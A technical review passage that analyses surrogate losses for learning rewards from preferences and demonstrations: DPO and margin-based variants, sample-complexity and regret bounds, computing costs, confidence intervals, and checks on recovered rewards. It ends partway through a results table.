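For the logistic loss and ε = 0.01, the excess is at most 0.005 (calculated here). A model can therefore come close to the minimum surrogate loss and still rank the pair wrongly.

The proof is sound, but it supports less than the claim in the paper's abstract that driving the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. In the proof, the logistic loss of the zero reward stays at log 2 ≈ 0.69. Every tied or misranked pair has at least that much loss, so an average loss of 0.07 means at most about 10 per cent of pairs are tied or misranked. The theorem applies when even the best model in the class has a high surrogate loss on the pairs in question.

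The negative theorem also doesn't apply to a class in which any reward can be multiplied by any positive number. If one model in such a class ranks a pair correctly, scaled-up copies separate the two responses as widely as we like, so the class isn't equicontinuous. Yet Mohri and Zhong use this same freedom to explain why margins work for language models, whose raw outputs have no upper limit. The theorem is more relevant to models with limits on their weights or outputs.

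Mohri and Zhong prove that if a finite set of comparisons has no conflicting labels and some model ranks every pair correctly, scaling up that model's outputs drives the DPO loss to zero while keeping every pair in the right order. Real raters disagree, however, so their labels usually conflict.

The practical harm also depends on how often hard pairs occur and how much misranking them matters. If near-synonyms make up 1 per cent of comparisons, misranking them all adds at most one percentage point to the ranking error. These mistakes may barely affect users, because two responses that mean the same thing usually have similar true rewards. They matter more when a small difference in wording has a large effect, such as a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg.

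### Margins as a remedy

Mohri and Zhong prove that if every model separated every pair by at least γ, the excess ranking error would be at most the excess logistic loss divided by γ, where the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). With γ = 0.5, an excess loss of 0.01 would mean an excess error of at most 0.02.

A neural network generally can't satisfy this condition. Suppose it prefers response A for one prompt and response B for another. As the prompt changes continuously from one to the other, the difference in scores has to pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore shift the loss instead of restricting the models, and minimise Φ(m − γ). Every misranked pair then costs at least Φ(−γ), which gives

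ranking error ≤ average shifted loss / Φ(−γ).

The paper describes a margin as necessary for consistency, but the same inequality holds with γ = 0. The shifted loss is also continuous and decreasing, so the negative theorem applies to it too. The paper's new bound is compatible with that theorem because it includes an extra term for the model's inability to meet the margin. For the pair with scores at most 0.01 apart and γ = 1, that term is about 0.994 (calculated here), so the bound still guarantees almost nothing in the case that motivated it.

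A margin also changes the recovered reward. With γ = 1, the logistic loss reaches its minimum at reward gaps of 0.37, 1.78 and 3.90 for majorities of 55, 75 and 95 per cent, compared with 0.20, 1.10 and 2.94 without a margin (calculated for this report). The order is still right, but the gaps no longer match the differences between Bradley-Terry rewards.

Mohri and Zhong let the margin grow with the difference in meaning between the responses, so that the loss doesn't force apart the scores of responses that mean the same thing. Their method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), subtracts τΔ(y, y′) from DPO's score, where τ is a constant and Δ can be the distance between embeddings. Maximum margin planning uses a similar margin for demonstrations. The corresponding theorem covers a version that divides each pair's loss by its value at minus the margin, but the SA-DPO objective omits this weighting.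 Distance in meaning is also an imperfect guide to preference, since raters may be indifferent between two very different answers.

### Ranking the losses

Mohri and Zhong then ask which loss works best when no model can separate two responses by more than K and the margin γ is larger than K. They compare losses by the ratio Φ(K − γ)/Φ(−γ), which is the best bound on the ranking error that such a model can achieve. For a hinge raised to the power k, the ratio is (1 − K/(1 + γ))ᵏ, so it falls as k increases. The table, calculated for this report, uses K = 2 and γ = 4.

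| Loss | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.60 |
| Logistic | 0.53 |
| Squared hinge | 0.36 |
| Cubic hinge | 0.22 |

On this basis, Mohri and Zhong rank the cubic hinge first, then the squared losses, then the logistic loss. This ranking compares bounds rather than errors. A model that separates every pair by K in the right direction makes no errors under any of the four losses.

The ratio also takes no account of conflicting labels. A mislabelled pair with a score of −3 has a loss of 4 under the hinge and 64 under the cubic hinge, and the gradient with respect to the score is 48 times as large under the cubic hinge. For majorities of 55, 75 and 95 per cent, the cubic hinge gives reward gaps of only 0.05, 0.27 and 0.63 (calculated here). A loss that rises more steeply for misranked pairs may help a limited model fit clean labels, but it gives more weight to labelling errors when the labels are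 noisy.

### Experiments with margins

Mohri and Zhong tested the losses on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, with a margin of 1 and a small number of trainable weights. Ranking accuracy was 71.6 per cent for the logistic loss, 94.5 for the squared loss and 99.7 for the cubic hinge. This order matches their theory. The figures probably measure how closely the model trained with each loss fitted the training labels, because raters disagree too often for 99.7 per cent to be plausible on new comparisons.

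Another experiment used 100 pairs of near-identical responses. DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 with a final score gap of about 1.70, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 with a gap of about 6.32. SA-DPO therefore separated the synonyms further, although Mohri and Zhong take the losses as evidence that DPO creates spurious differences between synonyms and SA-DPO does not. Because SA-DPO subtracts a margin from the gap, DPO's loss is no higher than SA-DPO's at any given gap. DPO's loss therefore stalled because of how training went, not because its loss function prevents lower values.

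The tests on broader preference data are more informative. The table shows ranking accuracy on test pairs from UltraFeedback, averaged over five runs with Llama-3-8B. "Distinct" and "similar" refer to distance in meaning, and the hardest fifth contains the most ambiguous pairs.

| Method | Distinct pairs | Similar pairs | Hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no margin | 76.6% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
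| SimPO, fixed margin | 78.0% | 72.2% | 65.0% |
| SA-DPO, adaptive margin | 79.0% | 73.4% | 70.0% |

Mohri and Zhong set SA-DPO's average margin equal to SimPO's, so a larger average margin does not explain the gains. The two methods also score responses differently, so the gains may not come from the adaptive margin alone. On a second dataset, with a different language model, SA-DPO beat SimPO by about one percentage point on both kinds of pair.

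SA-DPO's generated text beat standard DPO's 58.5 per cent of the time on 200 prompts, as scored by an automatic judge, PairRM. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated here, is about 52 to 65 per cent, which suggests a real but possibly small advantage. The test did not include a comparison with a fixed margin.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward needs accurate gaps. They require only order consistency, meaning that the learned reward ranks any two responses in the same order as the true one. The learned reward is then an increasing function of the true reward, so a system that generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one makes the same choice under both. By this standard, the hinge loss is as good as the logistic loss on any single pair.

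The argument depends on how the system uses the reward. With a KL penalty, the gaps between rewards determine the policy, as in the tables above. Their order is also insufficient when rewards add up over several steps. In an example constructed for this report, one route earns 3 and then 0, and another earns 2 and then 2. The second route is better, with a total of 4 against 3. Squaring every reward preserves the order of the individual rewards, but the first route then has the higher total, 9 against 8.

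Another condition, which Sun and colleagues assume, is that raters label a pair correctly with a probability that depends only on the difference in true reward, is at least a half, and rises with that difference. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition, as do many others. If the condition holds and every pair appears equally often, a response with a higher true reward wins more comparisons in total. The logistic and squared losses then both rank responses by total wins, so they recover the right order even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong.

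Without that assumption, a loss can fail to recover the majority's order even when that order is clear. In a constructed example, B and C take the same approach, but C contains an obvious mistake, so 95 per cent of raters prefer B to C. A takes a different approach that divides the raters, with 55 per cent preferring A to B and 60 per cent preferring A to C. Rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C would agree with the majority on every pair, but none of the losses recovers that order.

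| Loss | Rewards for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| Logistic | (1.06, 1.43, 0) |
| Hinge | (1, 1, 0) |
| Squared | (0.47, 0.63, 0) |

The logistic and squared losses rank B above A, even though A narrowly beats B, because B's large win over C has more effect on the fitted rewards. Each loss is consistent when every pair has its own free score, but here the three pairs share three rewards, so the losses cannot fit each pair independently.

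Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the labels orders most pairs correctly, but the theorem requires very accurate labels. Suppose the model agrees with 99.75 per cent of labels, and raters are at least 97.3 per cent accurate on all but a share κ of comparisons (the numbers are illustrative). The theorem then guarantees the correct order on at least 75 per cent minus κ of pairs. In the example with rewards of 0.81, 0.41 and 0, even the true reward agrees with only 63 per cent of labels, so the theorem does not apply.

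Requiring only order consistency does allow more methods. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without using the response it was compared with. The classifier's log-odds of winning then serve as the reward. In the example with rewards of 0.81, 0.41 and 0, this gives (1.20, 0.60, 0), which is in the right order but about 1.5 times the true rewards. In the example with the divisive response, it also ranks B above A. Both results were calculated for this report.

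### Asking how strong a preference is

If raters all agree, their choices show which of two responses they prefer, but not by how much. Margins based on meaning are only guesses at that difference. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose asking annotators about it directly. An annotator sees two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and judges which is stronger. The researchers argue that this judgment is easier to make consistently than a numerical rating.

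If the preference for A over B is stronger, the true rewards satisfy r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D). Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the current gap on the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(m_strong − m_weak)))

Chittepu and colleagues treat m_weak as a fixed number during training, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. To keep training stable, they also restrict the margin to a set range and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

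The method was tested on UltraFeedback, where language models had scored every response. The difference in scores determined which preference was stronger. One version compared every preference with the same number of weaker ones. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, its accuracy on test preferences was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the best baseline. It also beat a version of DPO that used the score differences themselves as margins.

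Another version drew pairs of preferences at random, so it fit strong preferences more often. It was less accurate overall, but its reward gaps correlated most strongly with the score differences. The more accurate version did better on weak preferences and worse on strong ones. An analyst who only needs the order of two responses might prefer the more accurate version, while one who will train a policy with a KL penalty has reason to prefer the random-pair version because its gaps are more faithful.

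## Computing time and data requirements

An analyst usually fits a reward by starting from a guess and improving it through many small updates. The total computing time is the time per update multiplied by the number of updates. The choice of loss affects both, and also how many demonstrations the analyst has to collect.

### The cost of one update

A planner that works backwards from the last step evaluates every action in every state at every step. For example, a task with 10,000 states, 4 actions, 2 possible outcomes for each action and 100 steps would take 10,000 × 4 × 2 × 100 = 8 million operations.

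Computing a hinge loss requires running such a planner on rewards raised by the margin. If the margin is a sum over steps, raising the rewards adds almost no computation. The suboptimality loss uses the same planner without the margin. A likelihood loss uses soft value iteration, which performs the same 8 million operations with a soft maximum in place of the usual maximum. A forward pass then calculates how often the soft policy reaches each state, which roughly doubles the computation.

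The number of planner runs can matter more than the computation in each run. In maximum margin planning, the margin depends on the demonstration, so a full update on 1,000 demonstrations takes 1,000 planner runs, or 8 billion operations. Using a few randomly drawn demonstrations for each update avoids most of these runs but makes the updates noisier. The soft policy depends only on the reward and the dynamics, so one round of soft value iteration is enough for all demonstrations from the same environment.

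The hinge loss is easier to compute when there are too many options to list, because it requires finding only the best one. Suppose a depot assigns 20 parcels to 20 vans, one each. A standard algorithm finds the best assignment in on the order of 20³ = 8,000 operations. The soft maximum requires a sum over all 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, and no known algorithm computes such sums exactly in time polynomial in the number of parcels.

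For sequences in which each choice interacts only with the one before, the two losses take about the same computing time. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) considers labelling L words with K possible tags. Finding the strongest rival and computing the likelihood gradient both take on the order of LK² operations. If that is too slow, an analyst can estimate the likelihood gradient from sampled sequences, but halving the noise takes four times as many samples.

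With an adversarial loss, the computing time for a round of training depends on the size of the batch and the networks, not on the number of states, so the approach suits robots with continuous movements. But the policy update needs new experience from a simulator or the real environment, and training may take many rounds.

Classification-based methods do not need a planner during training. RCAL, the method by Piot and colleagues that applies a margin to single actions, scores only the actions available in recorded states. With 10,000 recorded steps and 4 actions, one pass over the data computes 40,000 scores for the classification loss.

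Another way to avoid repeated planning is to estimate the expert's policy first and work out the reward afterwards. Van der Laan and colleagues trace this idea to Hotz and Miller (1993), who used choice probabilities to estimate an economic model without repeatedly solving its dynamic programme. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, fit the policy by penalised maximum likelihood. They then use least squares to pick one reward from all those compatible with that policy, a linear problem that they solve once.

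### When the planner is only approximate

Exact planning can be too slow, for example when each option is a delivery route through hundreds of addresses. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case, stochastic approximate mirror descent, and proved convergence rates for it. It is stochastic because each update uses a random part of the data, and approximate because the planner may return a good option instead of the best one. Mirror descent adapts the step to the shape of the set of allowed weights. For instance, if the weights are positive and sum to 1, it can multiply each weight by a factor instead of adding to it.

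A short argument shows how much harm an approximate planner does. Suppose it returns an option y whose score, including the margin, is within ε of the highest. Let g be the features of y minus those of the expert's option. For any other weights v, the subgradient inequality for the augmented loss then weakens to

ℓ(v) ≥ ℓ(w) − ε + (v − w)·g.

With suitable step sizes, the algorithm can still bring the average loss to within about ε of its minimum.

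Training can stop too early if the planner misses the best route. In the three-route example, with weights (1, 0.5) and a margin of 1, the expert's route A scores 1, while B scores 1.5 and C scores 1 with their bonuses. If the planner overlooks B and returns C, the loss appears to be zero and the updates stop, although the true loss is 0.5. Giving the planner more time towards the end of training can guard against this.

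### Why the circumcenter is hard and the incenter is not

Even with a perfect planner, some ways of choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations are computationally intractable. One is to choose the circumcenter of the cone of consistent weights. Evaluating a candidate circumcenter requires finding the direction in the cone furthest from it, and Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that this step alone is equivalent to maximising a quadratic function over a polytope. That problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

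The direction in the cone furthest from a candidate center always lies along an edge, and a cone can have far more edges than faces. If its flat slice is a 50-dimensional cube, it has 100 faces but 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ edges. Checking every edge can be avoided for a cube, because of its symmetry, but not for general polytopes. The incenter should be as far as possible from the nearest face, so evaluating a candidate requires only its angle to each of the 100 faces. Finding the best candidate is the convex problem described earlier.

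However, each alternative to the expert's choice can add a face. With billions of possible routes, the list of faces is itself too long, so the analyst must instead use a planner that finds the most demanding constraint.

### How many demonstrations the min-max loss needs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that, with the min-max version of the likelihood loss, both the imitation error and the squared error in the weights fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The imitation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's distribution over paths to the learner's, minus the lowest divergence that any allowed reward achieves.

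Earlier bounds on the excess risk fell only as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and grew with the square of the number of steps. Reducing the guaranteed error by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many demonstrations under a 1/√n bound, but 10 times as many under a 1/n bound.

The theorem assumes that the reward is linear in d bounded features, the task has a fixed number of steps, the demonstrations are independent and the temperature τ is positive. The loss must also curve upwards in every direction at the best weights, and n must exceed a threshold that rises as the temperature or this curvature falls. The expert need not choose by softmax or visit every state.

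The faster rate comes from the curvature of the loss. With linear rewards, the loss on a sample equals the loss with unlimited data plus a tilt:

L̂(w) = L(w) − w·Δ,

where Δ is the error in the expert's estimated feature expectations, typically of size 1/√n. Older arguments bound the harm by the length of the weights times the size of the tilt, which gives 1/√n. But suppose L has the shape of a bowl, ½hx² in one dimension. The tilt moves the lowest point from 0 to Δ/h, and the true loss there is only Δ²/(2h), which is proportional to 1/n.

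This argument would fail if the loss's curvature could drop abruptly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rule that out using pseudo-self-concordance, which limits how quickly the curvature changes in relative terms. If the weights move by a distance r, the curvature in any direction changes by a factor of at most exp(rB/τ), where B bounds the difference, summed over a path, between the features of the expert's actions and the policy's average features.

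For the driver who takes A, B and C on 70, 10 and 20 per cent of trips, the true weights at τ = 1 are 1.25 for the main road and −0.69 for the tunnel. The table gives the typical errors, calculated here from the standard large-sample formulas.

| Trips | Standard error, main road | Standard error, tunnel | Expected excess divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.010 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.0025 |
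| 1,600 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.0006 |

Collecting four times as many trips halves the errors in the weights, which divides the squared errors and the divergence by four. The tunnel's weight is less certain because the driver rarely uses the tunnel.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound that holds even if we already know roughly where the true weights lie. For any method, there is some expert with weights in that region for which the squared error is at least a constant times τd/n, with probability at least one half. This matches the upper bound, up to logarithmic factors, in the simplest case, where the expert fits the model and every action has a deterministic outcome, so no method can do much better there.

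### Errors in directions the data do not inform

These theorems multiply the squared error in each direction by the curvature of the loss in that direction. Suppose a third feature equals 1 on every route because all trips start on the driver's own street. Its weight could be 0 or 1,000 without changing any choice, so the loss is flat in that direction and more trips would not help estimate the weight. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the flat directions are exactly those that leave the probabilities of all paths unchanged, and that they are the same at all weights. The analysis therefore applies once these directions are excluded.

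Nearly flat directions need more care because the weighted error barely reflects mistakes in them. If the driver takes the tunnel on only 0.1 per cent of trips, an error of 1 in its weight adds about 0.001 to the weighted squared error (calculated for this report). Such a small penalty is reasonable if the aim is to imitate the driver on the same roads. But if the other routes close, the decision depends on that weight, and a small weighted error is little evidence that the weight is right.

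Random outcomes also raise the number of demonstrations needed, because the expert's luck counts as evidence of preference under the min-max loss. In the earlier choice between a car park and a street where a space is free half the time, suppose the true reward for finding a space is 0. At τ = 1, the estimate of this reward has a variance of 48/n under the min-max loss and 16/n under the likelihood loss (calculated here), so the min-max loss needs three times as many trips for the same precision. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect the likelihood loss to remove this gap in general when the expert fits the model, but the likelihood loss may not be convex. They leave open whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable when outcomes are random.

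Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy without inferring a reward, can also reach a rate of d/n, where d is the number of policy parameters. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs less data when the reward has fewer parameters than the policy. In the task with 10,000 states and 4 actions, a reward may have 5 weights, while an unrestricted policy that is the same at every step has 30,000 free probabilities. Cloning is the better choice if a short formula describes the policy but no allowed reward produces it.

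### Learning from one decision at a time

Some systems must learn before they have a complete dataset. A navigation app might recommend a route, record which one the driver takes and adjust its weights before the next trip. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, evaluate such a learner by its regret, which is the total value lost by following its recommendations, as measured by the expert's true weights.

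Bärmann and colleagues showed that simple gradient steps on the suboptimality loss limit the regret after T rounds to the order of √T. Later methods reached the order of d ln T, where d is the number of weights, but they keep every past observation as a constraint. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that the method by Gollapudi and colleagues takes at least on the order of d⁵T³ operations per round, plus one planner run. With 10 weights and 1,000 rounds, that is about 10¹⁴ operations per round.

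The paper's own method, an online Newton step, also has regret of order d ln T, but its computing time per round does not grow with T. Each round requires one planner run, an update of about d² operations, and a projection that keeps the weights in the allowed set. The update uses a d × d matrix that records how much past rounds have revealed about each direction in weight space, and it changes the weights more in directions where they have revealed less.

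The proof relies on the expert being optimal. Write ŵ for the learner's weights, ŷ for its recommendation and x for the expert's choice, and let

z = (ŵ − w*)·(φ(ŷ) − φ(x)).

1. This number is the sum of the learner's regret in that round and the suboptimality loss of ŵ. Neither is negative, so z lies between 0 and some bound B, and z² ≤ Bz.
2. For a step-size parameter η, the online Newton step guarantees that Σz is at most a constant times (d ln T)/η, plus ηΣz².
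3. With η = 1/(5B), the last term is at most a fifth of Σz. Moving it to the left leaves Σz, and therefore the regret, of order Bd ln T.

A suboptimal expert breaks the first step, because z can be negative. Sakaue and colleagues then run about ln T copies of the Newton step with different step sizes and combine their answers, an existing technique called MetaGrad. The regret bound becomes

d ln T + √(Δ_T d ln T), up to constants,

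where Δ_T is the expert's total shortfall from the best options. Regret now compares the learner with what the expert actually did, so a low value means only that the learner does about as well as the expert. If the expert loses 0.01 in each of a million rounds and d = 10, the added term is about 1,200, or 0.001 per round (worked here, ignoring constants). A bound that grew in proportion to Δ_T would add 0.01 per round however long the learning went on.

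No learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than d. If each of the first d rounds tests a different weight, and earlier rounds reveal nothing about it, the learner can only guess the weight's sign. It then loses B/4 per round on average, or Bd/4 over the d rounds. The upper bound is therefore tight apart from the factor ln T.

Low regret does not guarantee accurate weights, since a weight that never affects a decision causes no regret. Sakaue and colleagues also convert their result into a guarantee for a fixed dataset. This guarantee bounds the suboptimality loss of the average weights, so it is useful only if the analyst excludes the zero reward, for example by requiring positive weights that sum to 1.

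### From surrogate error to decision error

A surrogate loss close to its minimum is useful only if it implies few bad decisions. If a share q of drivers prefers A to B, choosing B raises the wrong-choice error by 2q − 1. The table, calculated for this report, shows how close each loss can be to its minimum while A and B tie, which leaves the wrong choice possible.

| Share preferring A | Extra error from choosing B | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
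|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

In general, a loss ε above its minimum allows an extra error of up to ε for the hinge loss, √ε for the squared loss and about √(2ε) for the logistic loss. The two smooth losses, squared and logistic, are almost flat where opinion is almost evenly split, so a wrong choice there barely raises them.

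But the smooth losses are easier to minimise. Mohri and Zhong give the standard rates. After k updates, gradient descent brings a smooth convex loss to within about 1/k of its minimum, while subgradient methods bring the hinge loss only to within about 1/√k. The square root in the smooth losses' error bound turns 1/k into 1/√k, so in the worst case the two advantages cancel. After 10,000 updates, both approaches guarantee an extra error of about 0.01, ignoring constants.

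### Linear-core surrogates

Mohri and Zhong claim to combine the two advantages in a family of losses they call linear-core surrogates. Each is a straight line for scores between −1 and 1, joined to smooth curves outside that range with no corner at the joins. With logistic curves, the loss at score m is

- 1 + 2 log 2 − m, if m lies between −1 and 1;
- 2 log(1 + e^(1−m)), if m is above 1;
- 2 + 2 log(1 + e^(−1−m)), if m is below −1.

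The linear part gives the loss a constant slope around zero, so the loss for a wrong choice is never close to zero. Mohri and Zhong prove that the excess decision error is at most the excess surrogate loss, as with the hinge loss. Because the loss is smooth, gradient descent also reaches the faster rate, which would reduce the error bound after 10,000 updates from about 0.01 to about 0.0001.

This version also recovers a different reward from the hinge. When a share q above a half prefers the first option, its expected loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1 + log(q/(1 − q)), which gives 1.20, 2.10 and 3.94 for majorities of 55, 75 and 95 per cent (calculated here). It therefore separates strong preferences from weak ones, which the hinge cannot do. But a tiny change in q around 50 per cent still makes the gap jump between −1 and 1.

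With more than two options, the guarantee assumes that the model can score every option independently in each situation, which a reward with a few shared weights cannot do. The bound also includes the gap between the best single model and the best separate scores, which more training does not reduce. Finally, the faster rate applies to the number of updates. The argument behind the 1/n rate for demonstrations does not carry over, because it relies on curvature that the straight part of the loss lacks.

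For sequences, Mohri and Zhong replace exact computation with sampled pairs of alternatives. This reduces the computation per update from the order of LK² to L, where L is the sequence length and K is the number of possible labels at each position. They tested the method on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with grammatical tags, with the number of tags inflated to 4,000. The sampled method reached 83 per cent accuracy in 4.5 seconds, against 78.4 seconds for an exact likelihood method with the same kind of network. Most of that gain presumably comes from sampling, since the exact method's computing time grows with the square of the number of tags. Real English tag sets are far smaller, and none of the tests involved inferring a reward from behaviour.

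Sampling also has a weakness that these tests may not show. Mohri and Zhong prove that the noise in their gradient does not grow with the number of alternatives, but their proof treats the gradient as an average over alternatives. If one path in a million is a serious rival to the expert's, a uniform sample will almost never include it, and the updates will carry little information about it, whereas a planner finds it directly.

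### Confidence intervals for rewards

A recovered weight is hard to interpret without a measure of its uncertainty. If the sample shares equal the true ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 70/10/20 driver's tunnel weight runs from about −1.45 to 0.07 after 100 trips (calculated here). This interval includes zero, so the analyst cannot yet rule out that the driver is indifferent to the tunnel. After 400 trips, the interval excludes zero, running from −1.07 to −0.31.

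Such intervals assume the reward has the right form. Economists have long computed them for models with a few parameters, but van der Laan and colleagues warn that a wrong form can bias the estimates and invalidate the intervals. Flexible machine-learning methods avoid this restriction, but they generally come without valid intervals because they smooth their estimates, and the resulting bias can shrink more slowly than the sampling error.

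Van der Laan and colleagues remove most of this bias. They first estimate the expert's policy and the dynamics by any suitable method, using the logarithm of the policy as a stand-in for the reward. They then add a term that cancels the first-order effect of errors in those estimates, leaving mainly products of errors. With 10,000 observations, two errors of 0.05 have a product of 0.0025, well below the usual sampling error of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Under their conditions, the final estimate from n observations has an error of order 1/√n and is approximately normally distributed, so the usual confidence intervals apply.

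The method can give an interval for the value of a given policy, for the value an expert would achieve after losing some options, or for the coefficients of a reward under a chosen normalisation. It assumes that the softmax model is correct, the discount factor is known and the expert takes every action with at least some minimum probability. The intervals cover only sampling error, so if the analyst wrongly sets the reward for quitting to zero, more data will produce a narrower interval around the wrong reward.

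The minimum probability matters because the reward depends on the logarithm of the policy. If an expert takes an action 1 per cent of the time, 100 visits to the state have a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it, in which case the raw estimate of its log-probability is minus infinity. Belomestny and colleagues use a penalty to control such errors, and prove finite-sample bounds for the reward that their two-step method selects. Their analysis covers a single long record of behaviour, in which successive observations are dependent, and separates the error in the policy from the errors in approximating the dynamics and solving for the reward.

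The table sets the costs beside the guarantees. The last column assumes two options and a model that can score them freely.

| Loss | Work in one update | Known rate or guarantee | Decision error from excess loss ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality | one planner run per demonstration used | online regret of order d ln T (Sakaue and colleagues) | no general bound |
| Hinge with margin | one planner run on raised rewards per demonstration used | within about 1/√k of the minimum after k updates | up to ε |
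| Likelihood or min-max | soft value iteration, or sampled paths | error of order 1/n for the min-max loss with linear rewards (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | up to about √(2ε) |
| Adversarial | one discriminator update and one policy update | the 1/n result applies only if rewards are linear and training finds the min-max solution | depends on the divergence |
| Policy first, reward second | classification, then one linear problem for the reward | finite-sample bounds (Belomestny and colleagues); confidence intervals (van der Laan and colleagues) | up to about √(2ε) for a likelihood fit |
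| Linear-core | sampled pairs of options | within about 1/k of the minimum after k exact gradient updates (Mohri and Zhong) | up to ε |

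## Testing a recovered reward before using it

Confidence intervals cover only sampling error. They don't show that the expert model is right, or that the data contained the comparison the user cares about. An analyst can look for these faults with the checks below, simplest first. Researchers have also compared methods by the rewards they recover, but in every experiment described here, at least one of the researchers had helped develop a method being tested.

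### Replanning where the data came from

The analyst computes a policy from the recovered reward in the original environment, then compares its feature expectations with the expert's on held-out trips.

The planner must use the same expert model as the loss. For the driver who uses A, B and C on 70, 10 and 20 per cent of trips, a softmax planner at temperature 1 with the likelihood weights (1.25, −0.69) reproduces the driver's feature expectations of (0.70, 0.10). An ordinary planner always takes A, which gives (1, 0), but this difference is not evidence against the reward. Chance can also cause a gap. In 100 held-out trips, the share that use A has a standard error of about 0.05, so a gap of that size is unremarkable. A much larger gap suggests that training stopped early, that the planner missed the best routes, or that the held-out trips differ from the training trips.

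Counting how often the learner picks the expert's action is a weaker test. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) compared three methods on a simulated task in which a boat crosses a grid in a changing wind. The true reward has six weights. Five lie between −1 and −4, but the weight on sailing straight into the wind is −100,000. Each method learned from 5,120 expert trajectories, and the reported results are averages over ten runs. Two of the methods are policy matching, which minimises the squared difference between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, and MWAL, which treats feature matching as a game against an opponent who picks the weights.

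| Method | States with the expert's action | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 93.9% | −11.76 |
| Policy matching | 90.9% | −1,630 |
| MWAL | 83.9% | −15,440 |

The expert's return was also −11.76. Policy matching chose the expert's action almost as often as the likelihood method did, but its loss was nearly 140 times as large. Ratia and colleagues found that a few moves into the wind caused most of the loss. Policy matching's loss corresponds to an average of only about 0.016 such moves per voyage (calculated here). Moves this rare would hardly change an overall distance between feature expectations, so the analyst should look separately at each feature that the expert avoids completely.

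The experiment is weaker evidence about the losses themselves. It included no hinge loss, and Montesano had co-developed the likelihood method. The other two methods' returns also varied widely with how the researchers approximated the gradient, with MWAL's ranging from −395 to −16,814.

A reward can also pass this check by reproducing the demonstrators' mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each simulated demonstrator used one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others, so with all five demonstrators in the data, four out of five got any given tool wrong. Averaged over datasets with one to five demonstrators, a maximum entropy reward scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one only 32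 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a constant reward.

Kim and colleagues' own method averaged 70 per cent. The user declares how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best return, and the method keeps only rewards under which every demonstrator stays within that limit. Among these, it picks the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor policy. Setting the limits requires extra information that an analyst may not have.

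They also tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum entropy. However, this error measures how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the *recovered* reward. A constant reward would have zero error, so a low error does not guarantee good decisions under the true reward.

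### Replanning under changed conditions

The next check is to change the environment or the options and plan again with the recovered reward. For the driver who always takes the main road (A) rather than the tunnel (B), different margins led to the weights (1, 0) and (1, −1) on A and B. Both fit the data perfectly.

If route A is closed, B and C tie under (1, 0), but C is better by 1 under (1, −1). The driver never had to choose between B and C when A was unavailable, so perfect imitation gives no evidence about which of them the driver would prefer. The table gives the regret from using each reward after the closure, calculated for this report on the assumption that the planner breaks ties at random.

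| Driver's true weights | Regret with (1, 0) | Regret with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0 |

All three possible drivers would have produced the same records. Replanning shows that the rewards disagree, but to settle the disagreement the analyst has to ask the driver or observe some trips while A is closed.

Some changes are much more informative than others. Suppose a softmax driver with temperature 1 has weights (10, 0). The driver takes the tunnel about once in 22,000 trips when A is open and half the time when A is closed. Each trip with A closed gives about 5,500 times as much information about the tunnel's weight (calculated here from the curvature of the likelihood loss).

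*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses this curvature to decide where to observe the expert next. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about what earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

They tested it on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method could use ten training environments and received 100 expert trajectories. They then measured the largest shortfall in return under the true reward across 1,000 new environments. In the "uniform" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two training environments, while in the "mixed" sets some pairs were much more alike than others.

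| Method | Worst shortfall × 100, uniform | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
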